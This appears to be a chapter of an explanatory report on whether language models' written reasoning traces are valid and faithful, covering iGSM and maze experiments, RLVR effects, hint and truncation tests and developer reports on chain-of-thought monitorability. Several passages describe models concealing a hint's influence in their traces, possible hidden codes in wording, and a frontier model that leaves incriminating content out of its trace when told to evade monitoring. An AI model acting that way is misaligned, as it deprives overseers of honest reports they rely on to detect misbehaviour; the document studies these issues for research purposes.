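The first two rows show accuracy, and the third shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. On Countdown, the critic did nearly as well as a true verifier. On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the model scored 44.2% before training. Imitation lowered that score slightly, while the critic raised it by about 13 points.

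Only the poems came from human experts. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and the DeepMath "demonstrations" were just final answers from an answer key, which a program could have compared directly with the model's answers. The evidence about human expertise therefore depends on how GPT-5 judged 256 test poems. Training on poetry was also less stable, and the rewards rose and fell as the model and the critic adapted to each other.

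Like a final-answer check, the critic judges only the finished answer and ignores the steps.

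## Does training on valid traces make a model write valid traces?

Checking every step of a trace in ordinary language takes expert readers, who often disagree. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends checking traces mechanically where possible, rather than judging whether they seem plausible. Researchers can do this with small models trained from scratch on artificial problems, where a program can determine what each step should contain. When these models solve a familiar kind of problem, their traces are usually valid, but on longer problems many of their right answers come with invalid traces.

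### A word problem that a program can check

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built iGSM, a generator of artificial school word problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* gives a small example, slightly reworded here:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
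- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The solution takes five operations:

- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16
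- organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The answer is 14. The walruses are irrelevant, and no sentence mentions the totals m and z, so the solver has to work out that they are needed.

The generator records which quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can put a trace through four checks:

1. The trace defines every symbol before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
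3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

The second check would reject a trace that computed m as A + w, even though A and Q are both 21. But the checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so it would accept m = Q − w = 3. In one published example, a trace multiplies the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. It passes all four checks even though its answer is 22 and the right answer is 20. In the iGSM results below, a valid trace is one that passes the checks, which is a slightly weaker standard than real validity.

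### Longer problems

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. The researchers then tested the model on 4,096 new problems of each length:

| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that pass the surface checks |
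|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The surface checks use only the trace itself, testing whether it parses, defines its symbols and gets its arithmetic right. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations pass these checks, and their mistakes show up only when the trace is compared with the problem. Usually, a step uses the wrong quantity. Most of the other invalid traces don't parse. One of these uses a capital U after defining a lowercase u, which a human reader might forgive. If only the invalid traces that pass the surface checks are counted, the share of right answers with an invalid trace falls from 31.6% to 16%.

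The decline happened mainly because the model became much less reliable at each operation, and only slightly because longer traces have more places to go wrong. At 15 operations, 98.8% of all traces were valid. If the model had stayed as reliable at each operation, about 98% would have been valid at 23 operations, but only 42% were.

At both 20 and 23 operations, about 32% of its invalid traces ended in the right answer, far above the 4% expected from a random guess between 0 and 22. In most cases, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, or a later step multiplied it by zero. These coincidences would be rarer in problems with larger numbers and fewer zeros, so the 31.6% figure depends partly on iGSM's arithmetic.

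Whether a model writes valid traces also depends on the training run. Ye and colleagues reported that their model got both the steps and the answer right on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. The replication reached 39.7% with the same recipe, and its researchers don't explain the gap. In Ye and colleagues' model, at most 23% of right answers can have come with invalid traces, or about 9% if invalid traces led to right answers as often as they did in the replication. Within the replication, this share was stable, at 32% in a second run and 29% in a run with twice as much training.

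Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a similar decline with mazes. Their models had to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, and the training traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of open cells. At each step it closes the open cell with the smallest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. It then opens the neighbouring cells that are not walls. The log has one line for each cell opened or closed.

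A program checks the trace by replaying it. It rejects the trace if, for example, a line enters a wall, closes a cell that was never open, or leads to a path that differs from the model's answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models with about 380 million parameters, each on 500,000 mazes. One learned from mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. The other learned from grids with randomly placed walls. It solved 56.2% of new grids of this kind, and 81.1% of its correct paths came with a valid trace.

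To test longer problems, they trained another model on loop-free mazes whose A\* logs had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16.2%, and 51.8% of those correct paths came with a valid trace. A model is much less likely to guess a correct path through a maze than a correct number in iGSM. But a single bad line makes a log invalid, so a rejected log may still contain most of a useful search.

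### Traces from the wrong problem

If models can give right answers with invalid traces, they may not need valid traces in training either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tested this by training a model on problems and their correct answers, each paired with a trace from an unrelated problem. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations.

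This success came from short problems. Nearly half of the test problems needed four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was 19.9%, while always answering zero would score about 15%. A model trained on answers alone did better, scoring 87.6% overall and 24.7% on the 15-operation problems. The network could evidently solve short problems without a trace, and the swapped traces made it slightly worse.

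The researchers also trained models on traces in which they had shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences and left the other sentences intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
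| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The 10% setting scrambles 21% of the tokens because the shuffled part always ends at the end of a sentence. The model learns to write a scrambled block followed by normal steps, so none of its traces pass the checker. Its accuracy still matches that of the model trained on valid traces.

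These traces fail a strict parser, but the scrambled block still contains useful information, including names and numbers from the right problem. In one example from the 30% setting, later steps use the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both are correct. In another, a later step takes the wrong number from the block, and the answer is wrong. So a trace can help a model even if parts of it are unreadable, but its content matters. When nothing readable is left, accuracy falls below that of a model with no trace.

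The maze results are harder to explain. The table shows how many mazes each model solved. The last two columns are caves, an unfamiliar kind of maze with open chambers and loops, and new mazes of the random-wall kind:

| Training mazes and traces | Loop-free | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, valid traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free, traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
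| Random walls, valid traces | 40.8% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, traces from other mazes | 45.8% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Here, models trained on swapped traces did at least as well as models trained on valid ones, and often much better. Repeating the random-wall experiment from different starting parameters gave the same ordering. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because models trained on a mixture of valid and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone.

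*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* offers a reason why swapped traces fail in iGSM. The unfamiliar mazes have a new layout but the same grid size, while longer iGSM problems need more calculations in sequence. A network can do only a limited number of these internally and has to write down the rest. The paper also cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens before the answer improved accuracy, so even an irrelevant trace might help by letting the network do more computation before it answers. Neither explanation has been tested directly in the mazes.

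The advantage of swapped traces disappears in a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A\* logs written out in English. On new mazes of the same kind, it solved 99.7% after training on answers alone, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with valid ones. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%, respectively, and every correct path from the model trained on valid traces came with a valid trace. On caves, training on answers alone worked best. The researchers call these results largely consistent with their earlier ones, but here swapped traces never gave a clear benefit over no traces.

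### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in other ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from another model and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Right answers, unaltered | 66.3% |
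| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. The claim about structure is well supported, since putting the steps in random order removed the whole benefit of training.

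The second half is too strong. Good traces improved accuracy by only 9.6 percentage points, so the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers is a third of the benefit. Replacing 70% of the digits removed almost half of it, and replacing all of them left the model barely able to answer. The model also knew arithmetic before training, so it could learn from a trace full of false sums when to check its work or try another approach. A model trained from scratch probably couldn't. The small pretrained models in Chandra and colleagues' experiments also learned something from traces with wrong answers.

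These experiments measured final answers only. They show which traces improve accuracy, but not whether the trained model's own steps are valid.

### Did the iGSM models learn to reason?

Ye and colleagues concluded that their models had learned a reasoning skill and had not just memorised templates. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates, far more than a network of this size could store, and no test template appeared in training. The models also solved problems longer than any in training. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

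They gave two further arguments that the models plan ahead. First, the models almost never computed a quantity that the answer didn't need. Second, small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could predict which quantities the answer needed before the model wrote any steps. On problems with 23 operations, they classified 94.7% of quantities correctly. When a solution first went wrong, the internal activity often already showed the mistake, with a quantity represented as ready to compute when it wasn't.

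*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* challenges the argument from short solutions. The training traces contained no unnecessary steps, so the models may have learned to leave them out by copying. When the researchers trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, down from 99.9%. Even the 40.2% overstates how selective the model was, because 37.8% of the problems contained no stated quantity that could be left out.

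Every training question asks about the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model that always works towards the end of the chain would appear to choose the steps the question needs. To tell these behaviors apart, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, a question about salivary glands makes both totals unnecessary. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the extra steps belonged to the original question's chain.

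The model seems to have learned to select the steps it needs, with a bias towards the kind of question it trained on. This is a weaker conclusion than the researchers' own, which is that the apparent planning depends on how the questions are posed. A model that always worked to the end of the chain would have added unnecessary steps to most of these solutions, but over 90% of the correct ones had none. Ye and colleagues had already run a similar test and found an average of about 0.5 unnecessary quantities per solution on their hardest problems. Their classifiers showed that the network had often wrongly marked these quantities as necessary.

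The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ye and colleagues' classifiers are evidence about computation inside the network, while the replication is about what a reader can infer from the written trace. The replication paper acknowledges that a model can produce an invalid trace and still do useful reasoning internally. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise object only to treating the text as a readable account of how the model reached its solution. Kambhampati also worked on the replication and the maze study. The validity checks can't settle whether a trace drives the answer.

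### What reinforcement learning does to validity

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with GRPO, a common method that samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows five of their models, each tested on the kind of maze it had trained on:

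| Traces used in fine-tuning | Mazes solved, before and after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, loop-free mazes | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| 25% swapped, loop-free mazes | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| 50% swapped, loop-free mazes | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Valid, random-wall mazes | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| 75% swapped, loop-free mazes | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

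After reinforcement learning, all five models solved more mazes, but in three of them a smaller share of the correct paths came with valid traces. The model trained on valid traces for random-wall mazes changed the most. The share of all test mazes it solved with a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%, so it lost some solutions with valid traces as well as adding some with invalid ones.

The models that started with the most valid traces wrote more of them after training, while the others wrote fewer. This may be because the reward is the same for valid and invalid traces with the same result, so training reinforces whichever way of writing reaches the goal more often. Five models are too few to establish this, and they differ in the amount and kind of training data.

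Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, asked whether bad fine-tuning data does lasting damage. They used OLMo-2-1B, a pretrained one-billion-parameter model, and inserted six kinds of error into human solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A program changed a number, operator or step and carried the mistake through the later calculations. Across 361 training sets, they varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the error affected the steps, the answer or both.

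With two attempts at each problem, the model solved 43.61% after fine-tuning on the original solutions and an average of 13.80% after fine-tuning on sets in which every example was corrupted. Reinforcement learning on the correct answers then brought accuracy to about 60% in both cases. The model trained on the worst corrupted set had solved almost nothing before reinforcement learning, but finished within two percentage points of the model trained on the original solutions.

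A model fine-tuned on just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored even higher after reinforcement learning, at 69.30%. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.00%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning.

Fine-tuning may have helped partly by improving the format of the answers. The scorer accepted only answers in an exact form, and the model without fine-tuning wrote poorly formatted traces. When each model had 32 attempts, the advantage of fine-tuning shrank to less than 10 points. The false sums themselves are unlikely to have helped. Eight examples with true sums led to 60.93%, but true and false sums gave similar results in larger sets, so the difference with eight examples may be due to chance.

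Misra and colleagues did not check the steps in the model's traces after reinforcement learning, so the recovery in accuracy doesn't show that the traces became valid. Most of the traces with right answers were probably valid, since the annotators for *ProcessBench* rarely found faulty steps in GSM8K solutions with right answers.

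## Is the trace a model writes the reasoning behind its answer?

Researchers have to experiment on a model to find out whether the steps of a trace produced its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways a trace can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information in a hidden code.

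### Cutting or altering the trace

The most direct test is to change the trace and see what happens to the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this with versions of Claude in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that how much the trace influenced the answer varied a good deal between tasks.

Suppose a model writes the four lines of Euclid's algorithm for 252 and 198, but a researcher makes it answer after the first line. If it still answers 18, it didn't need the other three lines. If it fails, the missing text mattered, but perhaps only because writing it gave the network more room to compute. Inserting a mistake is a better test of whether the content matters. If the researcher changes the remainder 36 to 30, a model that relies on this line should answer 6, the GCD of 54 and 30. If it answers 18, it may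 have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Paraphrasing the trace tests whether its wording carries hidden information. If accuracy drops when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

Altered traces are text that the model would not have written, so it may react to them unusually. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the trace unchanged. They restart the model 50 times from the end of each step, count how often it reaches its original answer, and define the step's importance as the change in that rate. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%.

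Few steps mattered this much, and readers can't easily tell which ones did. Language models that judged importance from the text did only somewhat better than a simple baseline. Training a judge for the task helped a lot on traces with wrong answers, but much less on traces with right ones.

A step can score low in this test and still be necessary, because the restarted model goes on reasoning. A division that it would write again every time scores zero even if the answer depends on it. The paper also reports that in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with its long "thinking" mode off, and 61% with it on, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from every point in the trace. Du and colleagues conclude that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the restarted model could write hundreds of further steps before answering, so the result may only mean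 that it solves these problems reliably when it can write out its reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches its answer to A, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

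Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mentions of the hint in their answers, though a short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

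Small differences between models in this test mean little, because three automatic ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so an answer that changes after a hint might have changed without one. Running each version of the question many times would help separate the hint's effect from chance.

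If a model repeatedly follows a hint without mentioning it, its trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Mentioning the hint proves less, because the trace could still misdescribe everything else. A model that often mentions one kind of hint may also rarely mention another. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on a set of logic puzzles.

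### Predicting answers to changed questions

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because stronger models fall for fewer hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The model answers a question and explains itself. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the predictor's accuracies in the two conditions, the score is

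$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%, and raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information specific to that model. The researchers reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces instead of explanations written for the user.

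Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

This test measures behaviour, so it can't show how the network computed its answer. An explanation might name the decisive fact about a patient and still describe steps the model didn't take. The test also suits judgement calls better than mathematics, where an observer can often predict a good model's answer just by solving the problem.

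### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a score and tracked it through RLVR. For a question $q$ and a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it must answer after the first $k$ tokens. The *causal importance of reasoning* is

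$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not, so

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(p) + H(q)\big),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

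Take the four lines of Euclid's algorithm again, and treat each line as one unit. The probabilities below are invented. Model A needs the lines to reach 18, and model B hardly does:

| Lines kept | Model A's probability of answering 18 | Divergence | Model B's probability of answering 18 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.397 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.9 | 0 |
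| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.255 | | 0.004 |

The *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then predicts the answer twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. With every 18 deleted, the four divisions still contain enough to work out the answer, so that trace should score 1. A trace that reads "apply Euclid's algorithm and take the last nonzero remainder" would score 0, because it doesn't contain the two numbers. A low score is good evidence that a trace is vague, though a trace with missing steps can still score 1.

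Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can score. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues take scores near zero to mean that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. A low score alone doesn't establish this, because a model that finds the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking it also scores at most about 0.1, even if it needed that first tenth.

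Better evidence comes from their next experiment, in which they trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks with low final scores for both properties, direct answering did about as well as writing a trace (5 percentage points more accurate on average). On tasks with a high score for either property, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. So the model could learn many of these puzzles without a trace, and rewarding the answer did little to encourage useful traces.

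Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on traces that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. They left the final answers out of this training. After RLVR, the scores were roughly:

| Traces in fine-tuning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
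| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 30% without the traces to between 50% and 63% with larger sets of them.

The other remedy adds the causal importance or sufficiency score to the reward during RLVR. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could get the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the score still improved.

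### Does RLVR make reasoning more correct?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about RLVR. They were responding to a puzzle about Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. RLVR raises this chance for a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up. Some researchers had concluded from this that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

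Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and the trace is accurate and complete. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts qualify, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Suppose 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 2 of those have a valid trace. Ordinary Pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, while CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

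The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each trace several times, and the researchers calculated the results three ways, accepting a trace if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US competition for school students, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K but stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

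The judge is the main weakness. The researchers checked some of its hardest cases by hand, but even trained human annotators often disagreed about errors in traces with right answers. The judge could also favour the explicit style that RLVR encourages. Still, the trained model did well even when every verdict on a trace had to be favourable.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the result. Let $v$ be the share of valid traces, and let $\alpha$ and $g$ be the chances that a valid and an invalid trace give the right answer. The average reward is $\mu = v\alpha + (1-v)g$. GRPO gives each trace a score, its reward minus $\mu$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and makes traces with positive scores more likely. With large samples, the average scores are

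$$\frac{(1-v)(\alpha-g)}{\sigma} \text{ for valid traces} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-v(\alpha-g)}{\sigma} \text{ for invalid ones.}$$

If valid traces are right more often ($\alpha > g$), training therefore favours them on average.

Invalid traces score lower than valid ones on average, but those that reach the right answer score just as high. With $v = 0.2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $g = 0.25$, the average reward is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49. Valid traces score +1.22 and invalid ones average −0.31, but the quarter of the invalid traces that reach the right answer also score +1.22. If these traces share a shortcut that nearly always works, training will strengthen the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to lead to right answers. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but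 a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The two results can both hold, because Wen and colleagues measured whether traces were valid, while causal importance measures whether the model used them. A model that retrieves the answer 18 from memory and then writes out Euclid's algorithm perfectly would score high on validity and low on causal importance. The theorem doesn't rule out such a model, since $\alpha$ and $g$ depend only on the text of the trace and the answer.

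The results overlap more on sufficiency, because a trace too vague to determine the answer should also fail a check for completeness. The difference in tasks probably matters most here. Few models can solve AIME problems without writing out a lot of working, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve many of the puzzles without any. The traces also improved on the puzzles where RLVR raised accuracy most. The results of both papers are consistent with RLVR improving traces when the model needs them to find the answer. They don't support a general claim that rewarding right answers produces good reasoning, and in the earlier maze experiments such rewards sometimes made valid traces rarer.

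### Errors that the answer doesn't use

Even a trace that the model needs can contain steps that play no part in the answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped 1,260 traces by five models as networks of steps, with links showing which steps build on which. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, they followed the erroneous steps written by three reasoning models:

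- 79.6% had no link to the final answer.
- 6.0% had a link to an answer that was right anyway.
- 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

Much of this would appear in a faithful record of a search, although Lee and colleagues see it as a sign of unfaithfulness. A model that tries an idea, finds a mistake and drops the idea leaves an unused error behind. The models often corrected themselves, and the corrected steps were right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the originals. Their comments on their own work also helped distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, since 78.1% of the steps they commented on favourably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those they rejected or doubted.

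Other language models identified the links by reading the text, and if they missed one, an error would look unused. Lee and colleagues also compared the links with a measure of influence inside the network. They hid one step from the model's attention and measured how much the probabilities of a later step changed. This measure predicted the links barely better than assuming that each step builds on the ones just before it. So an error that looks unused in the text may still have influenced the answer, and a step that the text cites may have had little effect.

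### Why imitation cannot settle the matter

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how well the student predicts the example's text, not how it arrives at its predictions. Suppose two students write out Euclid's algorithm for 252 and 198 equally well. One computes each line from the line before, while the other retrieves the answer, 18, from memory and writes the lines only because it has learned that they usually come first. If both assign the same probabilities to the tokens, their loss is identical, so the loss can't favour the student that uses its trace. Stopping both after the first line and asking for the answer would tell them apart, because only the second student could give it without the remaining lines.

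A better source of traces doesn't remove this difficulty, because a trace the student didn't write doesn't describe the student's computation. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which distillation still improved accuracy when the training examples put the explanation after the answer. An explanation placed there can help the student learn, but the student can't use it to work out an answer it has already given.

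Imitation can still make a faithful trace more likely. The o3-mini traces gave Qwen2.5-3B a way of working that reinforcement learning could build on. Developers can also choose problems that the student can't solve without writing a trace, since traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs them. They then have to test whether the student's traces are faithful.

### Training on the model's own behaviour

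Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, build such a test into the training. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question twice, once with a planted hint and once without.
2. A second model reads the trace from the hinted version and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its trace to state the hint's influence accurately. It has up to ten tries to make the prediction come out right.
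4. Fine-tuning makes the accurate traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The examples therefore depend on what this particular model does when the question changes. The training penalises the model only for misreporting the hint's influence, not for following the hint.

Before training, the second model recognised only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it recognised 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. In one ethics question, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trace from before training gave reasons for agreeing with the user. The trace from after training gave reasons why eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, followed by a statement that the answer would be adjusted to the user's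 view, and then the answer "no".

The improvement was about 35 percentage points for planted hints but only about 2 for more general changes to the question. In two of the four general tests, the gain came from more consistent answers, and the traces did not improve. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Hints *against* an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect, remained difficult. For Qwen3-235B, a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful but much narrower than describing its reasoning in general.

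### What developers report about frontier models

Most of the evidence on the most capable models of late 2026 comes from their developers and concerns *monitorability*, which is whether someone reading the trace can detect misbehaviour. A trace can make misbehaviour detectable without fully describing the computation.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI has found no evidence of hidden codes. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI reports Astra can complete far more tasks without any trace. This matters for faithfulness because the model has to reason in writing on fewer tasks.

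Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its traces are still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that the companies' methods differ too much to compare closely. Outside researchers can't repeat the measurements without the raw traces, which some developers shared with the evaluator METR for a pilot assessment in early 2026.

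## When does a trace pass the check without being right?

A final-answer check accepts an invalid trace whenever its answer happens to be right. Verifiers that examine the work itself make other mistakes, and they differ in what an acceptance guarantees:

| Verifier | What an acceptance shows | How wrong work can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The software has a fault, or the statement mistranslates the problem |
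| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
| Trained judge | A model found no serious error | The judge misses an error, with no bound on how often |
| Person | A reader found no serious error in the time available | The reader lacks time or expertise, or makes a slip |

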